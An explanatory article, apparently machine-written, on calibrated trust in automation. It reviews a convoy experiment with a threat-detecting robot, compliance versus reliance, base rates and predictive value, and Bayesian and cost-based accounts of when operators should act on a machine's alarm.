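# Calibrated trust in automation: how operators weigh a machine's decision against signs of danger

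## What an operator must judge when a machine reports danger

Researchers on trust in automation study when people accept or reject a machine's output and whether they are right to do so. Psychologists and engineers have worked on the subject since the 1980s, with machines that range from factory controllers and autopilots to robots and AI image classifiers. Some of these machines detect danger and report "threat" or "safe" to an operator, who must judge or act on the report and can often see part of the scene too.

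In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) put students in the role of a soldier who travels ahead of a convoy through a simulated town with a robot that carries sensors. The soldier and robot stop in a street of new, well-kept buildings. One suspicious object is in view and one passer-by looks angry, but there are no broken windows, no smoke and no crowd ready to fight. After about twenty seconds, a message on the soldier's screen says that the robot has classed the area as a threat.

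Danger cues are features the soldier can see that make a threat more or less likely. In this street the cues suggest safety but the robot's decision suggests danger, so congruence (the match between the decision and the cues) is low. The soldier must judge how likely this one message is to be right, which is a separate question from how good the robot is in general and from what to do about the message.

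### Trust as an attitude, compliance and reliance as behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Most researchers in the field start from this definition. The agent may be a person or a machine. Uncertainty is essential, since a soldier who could safely look inside every bag would not need to trust the robot about any of them.

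Earlier writers had used the word "trust" for a belief, an intention or an act, and Lee and See wanted to distinguish these. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and using the machine is behaviour, so trust is only one influence on whether an operator uses it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Another may distrust a machine but follow it anyway, because she is overworked or trusts her own observations even less.

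*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, gives an example from outside security work. Students who compared AI answers with human ones complained of the AI's false statements, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. Such interviews can show that people's behaviour doesn't always match their trust, but not how often this happens.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) divides operators' responses to warning systems into compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the machine signals danger, as when the soldier halts the convoy. Reliance is taking no precautions when the machine does not signal danger, as when the robot reports "safe" and the soldier drives on without a search. This is narrower than Lee and See's use of "reliance" for any dependence on automation. Meyer had already seen signs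 of the division in a 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of an on-off warning indicator.

Compliance (acting on a machine's alarms) and reliance (taking no action when it reports no danger) can change independently. An operator who has experienced many false alarms has a good reason to stop complying, but the false alarms alone give her no reason to start searching streets that the machine has classed as safe.

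### Trust in the decision and trust in the machine

Lee and See's definition does not specify exactly what the person trusts. They point out that a person may trust a whole system or only one of its functions, and that trust may change with the machine's performance from moment to moment or only over the long run. For the soldier, the distinction that matters is between trust in the decision (confidence that this one message is correct) and trust in the machine (a belief about the robot's general reliability). A soldier can think highly of the robot and still doubt the message because of conditions in the street.

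Lin and colleagues measured trust both in the robot's individual decisions and in the robot overall. After each of 24 scenes, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about the robot as a whole. Each person's average scene rating correlated with their questionnaire score at 0.50. The two measures therefore share only about a quarter of their variation, so one cannot stand in for the other. Averaging also removes the differences between scenes, which trust in the decision is supposed to capture.

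*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a different kind of machine, supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed 418 people in the United Kingdom the output of an AI classifier for skin lesions. Each person rated their trust in each of fifteen predictions, and completed a 30-item questionnaire on trust in the system before and after. The researchers used five sets of cases that differed in the quality of the predictions. Which set a person saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case trust ratings and only 0.2% of the variation in the final questionnaire. The case ratings therefore reflected the differences between the sets, though only weakly, while the questionnaire scores barely reflected them at all.

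Much of the dispute over whether operators reason well depends on the difference between judging one decision and judging the robot. If the soldier doubts the message because the street looks safe, she may be judging that one decision soundly without judging the robot's overall reliability. If she then trusts the robot less for the rest of the route, she has drawn a further conclusion, which needs its own reason.

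### How often a "threat" report is right

A machine can be 85% accurate without 85% of its "threat" reports being correct. Explaining why requires four terms. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the machine reports as threats. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that it reports as threats. The base rate is how often threats occur in a particular kind of situation. The predictive value, which is the figure the soldier needs, is the share of the machine's "threat" (or "safe") reports that are correct.

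Suppose a machine with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15 examines 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a threat.

| | Threat present | No threat | All scenes | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reports "threat" | 85 | 135 | 220 | 39% |
| Machine reports "safe" | 15 | 765 | 780 | 98% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 85% |

The machine is right about 850 scenes out of 1,000, so it is indeed 85% accurate. But it reports "threat" 220 times, and on 135 of those occasions nothing is there. Harmless scenes outnumber threats by nine to one, and 15% of 900 is a larger number than 85% of 100. (Accuracy is a strange yardstick here in any case. An operator who ignored the machine and called every scene safe would be right 900 times, which beats the machine, and would miss every single threat.)

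The predictive value can change even when the machine stays the same. In a district where half of the scenes contain a threat, the same hit and false-alarm rates produce 425 true alarms and 75 false ones in every 1,000 scenes, so 85% of the "threat" reports are correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the predictive value for any base rate.

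This is why the look of the street matters. Lin and colleagues give the example of police patrols, where graffiti, broken windows and damaged vehicles help an officer estimate how common threats are in an area. An operator may therefore be roughly right to believe the same machine's report of danger more readily in a derelict street than in a tidy one, but only if these cues really do go with danger. If tidy streets hold as many bombs as derelict ones, her mistake about the streets will make her trust in the machine's decisions wrong too.

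### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces the idea of calibrated trust to human-factors research of the 1980s and links overtrust to misuse of technology and undertrust to disuse. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they could have brought.

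*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test platform for AI systems, defines calibration with a formula. Let H be an estimate of the person's trust at a given moment and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, on the same scale. The gap is Δ = H − M. The designer chooses a threshold τ, and the person counts as well calibrated if Δ is between −τ and τ, overtrusting if Δ is above τ, and undertrusting if Δ is below −τ. A smaller τ makes sense where mistakes are more dangerous.

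M is the difficult part. An operator who has learned that the machine in the table is 85% accurate might give every report a confidence of 0.85. That is correct on average, but it is 0.46 too high for a "threat" report and 0.13 too low for a "safe" report. This operator lacks something close to what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

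Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six benchmarks, including the classifier's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the cases the person had seen, and the share of melanomas it caught. Ratings of single predictions came close only to the accuracy on cases seen, but questionnaire scores mostly came close to the share of melanomas caught. The researchers suspect that these matches may be due to chance. Whether or not they are, it is hard to call a person "calibrated" without naming the benchmark.

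*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that calibrating trust makes sense only where someone could in principle know the correct answer, and that researchers have stretched the concept to decisions where no such answer exists. Threat detection seems to meet this condition fairly well, since a bag either contains a bomb or does not. The condition is harder to meet when the machine judges that a bystander has aggressive intent, because if nothing then happens, it is not obvious how anyone could establish whether the machine was right.

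### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it rather than observe it directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in use. Sixteen use self-reports, nine use behavior, and a few use bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance, gaze and brain activity.

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask for a rating, often with a single question such as how much the person trusts the system. A rating takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every decision, which makes it the natural measure of trust in a particular decision. What people mean by their ratings is less clear. When Ventura and colleagues asked for separate ratings of trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, the correlations between the three ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Perhaps trusting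 a decision just means judging that it is probably correct, but people who answer three similar questions about the same picture may also be repeating themselves.

Questionnaires are well suited to measuring trust in the machine and cover more aspects of it, including whether the person finds the machine dependable or deceptive. They take longer, so researchers usually give them before or after the task and miss what happens during it. Kohn and colleagues report that the most widely used questionnaire, a twelve-item checklist, is biased towards positive answers and less sensitive than some alternatives.

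Behavioural measures include how often operators comply, how quickly they decide, how often they check the machine's work and how often they take over from it. Operators produce this data just by doing the task, but their behaviour may not reflect their attitude. A busy operator may comply because she lacks time, and a frightened one may rely on herself regardless of what she thinks of the machine.

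Simple agreement is an especially misleading measure of trust when the operator can see the scene. Someone who has already noticed smoke and broken windows will agree with a "threat" report whether she trusts the machine or not. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers therefore count compliance only where the person's first judgement differed from the machine's. Experiments on AI advice now usually ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found this design in 20 of them. It lets the researcher see who changed their mind, and whether they moved towards the correct answer or away from it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust do not reveal this, because a person can express high trust in a system merely because its advice agrees with her.

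### Rival explanations

If operators trust a "threat" report less on a tidy street than on a derelict one, researchers can explain this in at least three ways. The Bayesian explanation is that operators use the danger cues to estimate how likely a threat is, combine that estimate with the machine's report, and trust the decision in proportion to the probability that it is correct. A second explanation, based on attitudes and mental models, is that trust depends on how people already feel about machines and whether they see this one as an advanced tool or something closer to a teammate. A third is that operators use shortcuts instead of weighing the evidence. They follow the machine regardless of the scene (automation bias), ignore it, or accept its report whenever it matches what they already believe.

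## An experiment with a threat-detecting robot and visible danger cues

In their convoy experiment, Lin and colleagues varied both the danger cues in the street and the robot's report, so they could test directly whether trust in a decision follows congruence. It did, and the effect was large. They also write in the abstract that the result is "consistent with participants acting as Bayesian decision makers", but the experiment supports this claim much less strongly.

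### Scenes, reports and explanations

The participants were 62 men and 56 women aged 18 to 40, recruited from the psychology student pool of a state university in the southeastern United States, who took part for course credit. The research group had already described a simulator for this kind of study in *Trust In Autonomous Systems For Threat Analysis* (Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues, 2018). In the 2022 experiment, each participant travelled through the town in first-person view, as in a video game, and stopped at 24 places. Participants never saw the robot, only its text messages. The researchers told them that it used sensors and artificial intelligence, but that they should still search each scene themselves for weapons, suspicious objects and aggressive behaviour.

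Each scene showed about eight people and one of three levels of danger. Low-danger scenes had new buildings and one suspicious object. Medium-danger scenes had dirty, slightly run-down buildings with no broken windows. They also had two suspicious objects, such as a discarded duffel bag, and one or two people who looked upset or made violent gestures. High-danger scenes had broken or boarded windows, more suspicious objects, fire or smoke, and people who seemed ready to riot.

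The robot classed twelve scenes as safe and twelve as threatening, but the split differed sharply between the levels.

| Robot's report | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| "Threat" | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Lin and colleagues chose this split because they thought a robot whose reports were unrelated to the visible scene would quickly lose the participants' trust and make the results hard to generalise. The drawback was that the reports and the cues were correlated, and they clearly conflicted in only two of the 24 scenes.

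Each message also explained the robot's decision. Half of the participants, chosen at random, worked with a robot that relied on physical evidence, such as heat readings, chemical traces or an X-ray image of a weapon. For the other half, the robot inferred people's emotions and intentions from their breathing, posture, speech or facial temperature. Both groups saw the same scenes and decisions. The researchers expected the physical explanations to make the robot seem like an advanced tool and the psychological ones to make it seem more like a human teammate. The two groups' views of the robot differed only modestly. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how far it was making psychological judgements, participants given psychological explanations averaged 3.24, and those given physical explanations averaged 2.81.

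After the message, participants could look at the scene again up to three times. They then rated how likely a threat was, how anxious they felt and how much they trusted the robot's decision. They travelled to the next stop without learning whether the robot had been right.

### Trust when the report matched or contradicted the cues

Trust averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot reported "safe" in a low-danger scene or "threat" in a high-danger one, and about 2.5 when the report and the cues conflicted. This is a statistical interaction, since the effect of the robot's report on trust reversed between low and high danger.

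The interaction had a partial eta squared of 0.67. This means that once the analysis had removed the other effects, the interaction accounted for about two thirds of the variation that was left. The figure for the level of danger alone was only 0.053. Both figures describe each person's average ratings for the six combinations of report and danger level, and single ratings would be noisier. (The degrees of freedom printed for the analysis correspond to 116 people, two fewer than took part.)

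Lin and colleagues point out that 2.5 is well above the bottom of the scale, and take this to mean that participants did not entirely dismiss a robot that contradicted the scene. They may be right, but a group average cannot show whether most people were half convinced or some believed the robot and others rejected its report outright.

The type of explanation made almost no difference. The researchers expected participants to trust physics-based judgements more than psychological ones, as they had found in a 2019 study with written scenarios, but there was no such overall effect. The two groups of participants differed noticeably only when the robot reported a threat in a low-danger scene, and the interaction was small, with a partial eta squared of just 0.029.

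That result comes from a single scene, in which seven people stood near a bus stop by some office buildings. The physics group read that an X-ray camera had detected a weapon and several unknown objects. The psychological group read that voice analysis had detected agitated and disorganised speech, which they could not hear. Trust was fairly low in both groups but higher in the physics group. A scanner could find a hidden weapon that a passing soldier could easily miss, so the physics group perhaps had a better reason to doubt what they saw. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may also be due to some peculiarity of the two messages.

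Participants were slightly more confident in the robot's assessments (3.51 on average) than willing to act on its recommendations (3.44). The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.94). Participants only gave ratings and never had to stop a convoy or send it down a street, so the experiment didn't measure compliance or reliance as behaviour.

### Attitudes, anxiety and average trust

Before the task, participants filled in four questionnaires about machines and robots. The Perfect Automation Schema measures both high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, which is roughly the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is no good. The Human Interaction and Trust scale measures whether people intend to rely on a robot partner. The Negative Attitudes to Robots scale measures discomfort with robots, including with the idea of working with them. In the group's own Robot Threat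 Assessment scale, or RoTA, people rate their confidence in a robot's analysis of 20 security scenarios. The robot analyses physical evidence in ten scenarios and makes psychological judgements in the other ten.

The table gives the correlations between the main scales and each person's average trust over the 24 scenes. With 59 people in each group, a correlation within a group is statistically significant if it is at least about 0.26 in either direction.

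| Scale | All | Physics group | Psychological group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High expectations of automation | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| All-or-none thinking | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Intention to rely on a robot | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Negative attitude to interaction with robots | −0.29 | −0.21 | −0.38 |
| RoTA confidence, physical scenarios | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| RoTA confidence, psychological scenarios | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.42 |

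All-or-none thinking predicted lower trust in the physics group. One sentence in the paper's results attributes this effect to high expectations, but the paper's table and regressions do not. Most of the other scales predicted trust mainly in the psychological group. The researchers had expected this of the psychological RoTA scenarios. They had expected the physical RoTA scenarios and the intention to rely on a robot to predict trust mainly in the physics group, because they took both to reflect a view of the robot as a tool.

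In a regression, five of the scales together explained 18.2% of the variation in average trust, and allowing their effects to differ between the two groups explained a further 11.7%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen three of the five scales for their correlation with trust in the same data. In this analysis, all-or-none thinking and a negative attitude to interaction with robots predicted lower trust whichever type of explanation the robot gave. Only the two RoTA scales for psychological scenarios had effects that clearly differed between the groups.

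The RoTA scale had little independent support when Lin and colleagues used it. The HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale* (2025), an expert assessment of the questionnaire, notes that the original 2019 paper reported the scale's reliability but no test of its validity. The paper also confirmed the scale's structure on the same sample used to find it, which is not considered good practice. The 2022 experiment adds some evidence of validity, but the physical scenarios did not predict trust in the robot that used physical evidence, so it is doubtful that the scale separates two kinds of trust as neatly as intended.

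Attitudes help to explain why some people give higher ratings than others, while congruence explains why the same person trusts some decisions more than others. Fourteen of the 24 scenes were clear matches and only two were clear mismatches, so the average ratings contain little information about conflict, and the correlations mostly show who trusts a robot that agrees with what they can see.

Lin and colleagues had suggested that people with very favourable views of robots might give too little weight to the scene, and that people with negative views might be too sensitive to it. Testing this would have required comparing attitudes with how far each person's trust fell from matches to mismatches. Instead, they reported correlations at each level of danger, averaged over all eight scenes. At the low and high levels, seven of the eight scenes were matches and only one was a mismatch, so these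 correlations cannot show whether the suggestion is right.

Attitudes might also affect trust through emotion, if people who dislike robots become anxious and anxiety makes them distrustful. Anxiety rose with danger, from 1.59 in low-danger scenes to 2.12 in medium-danger and 2.63 in high-danger ones. The paper reports the same F value, 1287.21, for this rise and for the rise in perceived threat. That value fits the effect size for threat (0.918), but the effect size for anxiety (0.551) implies an F of about 141. The effect on anxiety was therefore real, but much weaker than the printed F suggests.

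In the psychological group, people who disliked the social influence of robots were more anxious at every level of danger, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.35. But anxiety and perceived threat did not explain the links between attitudes and trust, since most of the correlations changed little when the researchers controlled for both. In medium-danger scenes, for example, the correlation between trust and the intention to rely on a robot went from 0.50 to 0.52. Some RoTA correlations shrank in high-danger scenes, one from 0.48 to 0.33, but they remained significant. The researchers ran this check only in the psychological group, and students at a computer may not feel the kind of fear that affects trust in a real patrol.

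The check also found that people with higher RoTA scores perceived more threat. The table shows correlations of 0.34 and 0.39 in high-danger scenes for the two psychological RoTA scales, on confidence and action, but the paper's discussion wrongly says that these people perceived less threat. The correlations may be positive simply because people who trust security robots believed this one, which had classed seven of the eight high-danger scenes as threatening.

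All of these results describe people who never learned how well the robot performed. Lin and colleagues suggest that the influence of attitudes may fade as operators become familiar with a robot. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied 130 people who did a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector. They surveyed personal characteristics beforehand, sorted the participants into three types by how their trust changed, and used seven of the characteristics to predict a person's type. This suggests that personal characteristics may still matter once people have some experience of the machine, and that they may affect how trust changes as well as where it starts.

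### The claim that participants reasoned as Bayesians

Operators gave higher trust ratings to reports that matched the cues, as they would if they were using Bayesian reasoning. But they would show the same pattern if they only checked whether the robot agreed with them, without considering probabilities. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how likely each operator thought a threat was before she read the message and how accurate she believed the robot to be. They could then calculate how confident she should have been and compare that with her rating.

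Lin and colleagues did not measure how the danger cues alone affected people's sense of threat. Participants rated the likelihood of a threat only after reading the robot's message. Their average rating rose from 1.55 in low-danger scenes to 3.54 in high-danger ones, and the researchers treated this as a check that the cues worked. But the robot reported "threat" in one of the eight low-danger scenes and in seven of the eight high-danger ones, so the rise combines the effect of the cues with the effect of the reports. The cues must have had some effect of their own, since it is otherwise hard to explain why people trusted the same report so differently in different streets, but the size of that effect is unknown.

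Participants had no basis for estimating the robot's accuracy. They did not know its hit rate, its false-alarm rate, or the base rate of threats, and they received no feedback. The instructions asked them to consider whether the technology would plausibly work as intended. One participant might have assumed that the robot was nearly perfect and another that it was little better than chance, so the two could have given very different ratings even if both reasoned flawlessly.

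Lin and colleagues concede that they had no objective standard of calibration and could not define the optimal level of trust. They suggest that an explicitly Bayesian study would have to tell participants the base rate and how well the robot performs. The lack of a standard is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that trust was "appropriately sensitive" to the robot's behaviour and the danger cues. The experiment shows that trust was sensitive to both, but not whether it was as sensitive as it should have been.

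Another weakness is that the study tested each type of mismatch with only one scene, a problem that more participants would not have solved. Ratings from 118 people give a precise estimate of trust in the robot's report about one bus stop, but that bus stop may not be typical of tidy streets where a robot reports a threat. However, the two mismatches were of opposite kinds and trust was low in both, so one odd scene cannot account for the whole effect. With more scenes the effect might well be smaller, but it seems unlikely to disappear.

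Mismatches were also rare, with the robot agreeing with the cues in fourteen of the sixteen scenes where they clearly indicated low or high danger. A participant used to this agreement might have taken a sudden contradiction as a sign that the robot was malfunctioning, however likely she thought a threat was in that street. The medium-danger scenes had equal numbers of "safe" and "threat" reports, but they cannot show whether this happened because their cues did not point clearly either way.

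### Later experiments by the same group

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but members of the same group have run two related experiments, each of which addresses a weakness of the 2022 design. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) summarise both in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, a review of conflict between people and AI.

In one experiment, participants judged whether a human figure was a security threat. Some cues were visible in the picture, and others came in messages from a human or AI partner. The researchers had fixed the probability of a threat for every combination of cues and trained participants to tell strong cues from weak ones. This let the researchers compare the weight people gave each cue with the weight it deserved.

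Matthews and colleagues report that people used both kinds of cue "fairly rationally", but not perfectly. People gave some cues, including aggression, less weight when the partner reported them than when they could see the cues themselves. The 2022 experiment could not have revealed this kind of error because it did not establish how much weight the robot's report deserved. Matthews and colleagues cite that experiment as earlier evidence of fairly rational weighting, but the newer task supports the claim better. They describe the newer task's results only in words, so it is hard to say how serious the errors were.

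The other experiment again used urban scenes and a threat-assessing robot, but this time the robot disagreed with the participant in most scenes. Some participants could question the robot about its reasons in a scripted dialogue, and in one condition they also heard it think aloud. The control groups received either a single explanatory message or a statement of the robot's good intentions. The researchers expected dialogue and thinking aloud to increase trust and make people more willing to compromise, but both made the collaboration worse. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a talking robot may have seemed like an obstructive teammate, and that people were more tolerant of errors from something they saw as a tool.

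In the 2022 experiment, the type of explanation hardly affected trust, but the robot's decisions seldom contradicted the scene. The form of explanation may matter more when a machine often disagrees with the operator. However, a dialogue differs from a one-line message in many ways, and no experiment in this simulation has yet varied both the form of explanation and the frequency of disagreement.

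## The Bayesian account: trust as the probability that the machine is right

A Bayesian operator's trust in a machine's decision equals the probability that the decision is correct, given everything she knows. In the convoy experiment, the soldier knew what the street looked like and what the robot had reported. Combining the two with Bayes' rule leads her to trust the same report more in one street than in another, even though her opinion of the robot stays the same.

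### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a threat are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is not, so a probability of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Let T stand for a threat, N for no threat and R for the machine's report, and read the upright bar as "given". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each state once the report has arrived:

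P(T | R) = P(R | T) × P(T) / P(R)

P(N | R) = P(R | N) × P(N) / P(R)

Both lines contain P(R), the overall probability of getting this report. Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes it:

P(T | R) / P(N | R) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(R | T) / P(R | N)]

The odds that the machine's report is true (posterior odds) equal the odds before the report (prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if it is true than if it is false. For a "threat" report, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For a "safe" report, the odds are those of there being no threat, and the ratio is the share of harmless scenes that the machine reports as safe divided by the share of threats that it misses.

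On the Bayesian account, danger cues such as smoke and boarded windows raise the prior odds of a threat before the machine reports anything. The report then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio that depends only on the machine. This is valid only if the cues and the report are conditionally independent given whether a threat is present, which they would not be if the machine classified streets by their broken windows.

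### One machine in three streets

For the machine with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67, for both kinds of report. If the cues in a tidy street put the probability of a threat at 0.10, the prior odds are 0.11. A "threat" report raises the odds to 0.63, which is a probability of 0.39. The same calculation for two other streets gives the rest of the table.

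| Street | Prior probability of a threat | Probability that a "threat" report is right | Probability that a "safe" report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Run-down | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Derelict | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The soldier believes throughout that the machine is 85% accurate, so her trust in the machine is constant. But her trust in its decisions ranges from 0.39 to 0.98, and is high when the machine's report matches the cues and low when they conflict. We should therefore expect a congruence effect from someone who reasons well, even if she has no feelings about robots.

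When the report and the cues agree, the soldier should be more confident than either would make her alone. In the derelict street, the cues alone justify a confidence of 0.90 and the machine alone 0.85, but together they justify 0.98. Averaging the two would give only about 0.88. When they disagree, she should side with the stronger source. The "threat" report in the tidy street is more likely wrong than right, and would be unless the machine were more than 90% accurate.

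Weighing each report in this way improves decisions. Suppose a patrol passes through equal numbers of the three kinds of street, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A soldier who always accepts the machine's report is right 85% of the time. One who ignores the machine is right in 90% of the tidy and derelict streets but only half of the run-down ones, or 77% overall. A Bayesian soldier follows the cues in the tidy and derelict streets and the machine in the run-down ones, and is right 88% of the time.

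### The prediction in log-odds

Many ways of thinking would produce more trust in matches than in mismatches. Bayes' rule also implies something more exact, which appears when one takes logarithms and turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

With natural logarithms, a "threat" report adds 1.73 to the log-odds of a threat in every street if the machine is 85% accurate, and 2.94 if it is 95% accurate. The more accurate machine's report therefore adds 1.21 more in every street, although this constant difference is hard to see in the probabilities.

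| Prior probability of a threat | "Threat" report right, 85% accurate machine | "Threat" report right, 95% accurate machine | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

To test this, researchers would tell operators how accurate each machine is, show them scenes with known threat probabilities and ask for their confidence in each report as a percentage. They would then convert the answers to log-odds and check whether a better machine raises confidence by the same amount in every kind of scene. An equal rise in percentage points across scenes would count against the Bayesian account, which predicts an equal rise in log-odds.

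A related test works even when nobody knows the priors. The test is to add the log-odds that a "threat" report is right to the log-odds that a "safe" report is right, at the same level of danger. The prior raises one by as much as it lowers the other, so it cancels out of the sum. With the 85% accurate machine, the sum is 3.47 in all three streets. If an operator's sum changes with the look of the street, either she isn't combining the evidence by Bayes' rule or she thinks the machine works better in some streets than in others.

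### Reading the robot study's ratings as probabilities

In the convoy experiment, trust averaged about 4 out of 5 for matches and 2.5 for mismatches. Applying these formulas to those ratings requires an assumption about how they correspond to probabilities. If a rating of 1 means a probability of 0 and a rating of 5 means a probability of 1, with equal steps between, then a rating of 4 becomes 0.75, or odds of 3, and a rating of 2.5 becomes 0.375, or odds of 0.6.

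L is the machine's likelihood ratio, and D is the prior odds of a threat in a high-danger street. Assume the prior odds of a threat in a low-danger street are 1/D. For matches, D × L = 3. For mismatches, L / D = 0.6. Multiplying the two equations gives L² = 1.8, so L is 1.34 and the machine is 57% accurate. Dividing the first by the second gives D² = 5, so D is 2.24 and the prior probability of a threat in a high-danger street is 0.69.

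The ratings do not justify this calculation. Participants rated their confidence on a scale that attached no probability to any point, and someone could well have chosen 3 to mean "no opinion" rather than "fifty-fifty". The resulting numbers also seem implausible. Taken literally, they mean that participants thought the robot was barely better than a coin toss, and that a street with fire, smoke and a crowd ready to riot was only about twice as likely to hold a threat as not.

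The result is also very sensitive to how ratings are converted to probabilities. If a rating of 4 meant 0.90 and a rating of 2.5 meant 0.40, the implied accuracy would be 71% and the prior 0.79. Averaging across people is another problem, because a mean of 0.75 could come from a group in which everyone believed 0.75 or from one split evenly between 0.99 and 0.51, which imply very different odds.

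This calculation would not test the Bayesian account even if the rating scale were perfect. It uses two average ratings to find two unknowns, the robot's assumed accuracy and the prior belief about the street, so almost any pair of ratings would have produced an answer. A Bayesian model can fit nearly any result when these beliefs are not measured separately.

### Costs and the decision to act

Knowing how likely a report is to be right does not settle what to do about it. Halting a convoy for nothing wastes time, while driving past a bomb may kill people. Let p be the posterior probability of a threat. If the soldier acts, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), where C(false alarm) is the cost of acting when nothing is there. If she does not act, it is p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of ignoring a real threat. Acting is the cheaper choice when

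p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

It can be rational to obey an alarm that is probably false, because the threshold for stopping depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is a 0.5 probability of a threat. If a miss is 20 times worse, it falls to 1/21, or about 0.048. The "threat" report in the tidy street has a 0.39 probability of being correct, about eight times that threshold, so the soldier should stop.

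With this threshold and the 85% accurate machine, the soldier should follow the machine only when the prior probability of a threat is between about 0.9% and 22%. Below that range she should drive on even after a "threat" report, and above it she should search even after a "safe" one. In the run-down street, a "safe" report is 85% likely to be right, but she should still search because a 15% chance of a bomb is far too high. Her trust could be perfectly calibrated even though an observer might conclude that she distrusts the machine.

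The convoy experiment could not separate trust from action in this way, because neither kind of mistake would have cost the participants anything.

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) describe an airport officer whose detector is correct 95% of the time both for bags with threats and for bags without. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the likelihood ratio is 19, and an alarm is right only 16% of the time. Leaving aside how bad each kind of error is, they conclude that the officer needs to search by hand only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But the officer does not know which 16 contain threats. If a missed threat is 20 times worse than a wasted search, she should search all 100, because a 16% chance of a threat is well above the threshold for searching.

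The same reasoning explains why designers often prefer a machine that gives too many alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an experiment on imperfect alerts, supports that preference. Alerts that gave four false alarms for each miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task, whereas systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance.

An operator may also read the message before she looks closely at the scene. In this case the machine's report changes how much visible evidence she should require. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the formula from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of how a person or device tells signals from noise. The operator should act when what she sees is at least β times more probable under a threat than under no threat, where

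β = [(1 − P) / P] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

and P is the probability of a threat before she looks. (Douer and Meyer write the costs as differences between the values of right and wrong responses, which comes to the same thing.) Suppose that P is 0.10 and both mistakes cost the same. Without a machine, β is 9. After a "threat" report from the 85% accurate machine, P rises to 0.39 and β falls to 1.6, so fairly weak signs of danger are enough. After a "safe" report, β rises to 51. The machine now sets the prior and the scene supplies the evidence, but the final probability is the same, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

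### Where the account comes from

Researchers on warnings worked out most of this account before anyone applied it to robots. Meyer's 2004 paper on hazard warnings uses the example of a simplified cockpit warning for carburettor ice, which can stop an aircraft's engine. In his normative analysis of how a person ought to respond, compliance should depend on the predictive value of an alarm, meaning how often alarms are right, and reliance should depend on how often the absence of an alarm is right. Neither should depend on the other figure. Meyer also listed features of the task and the operator among the influences on behaviour, so he did not expect the calculation alone to predict what people do.

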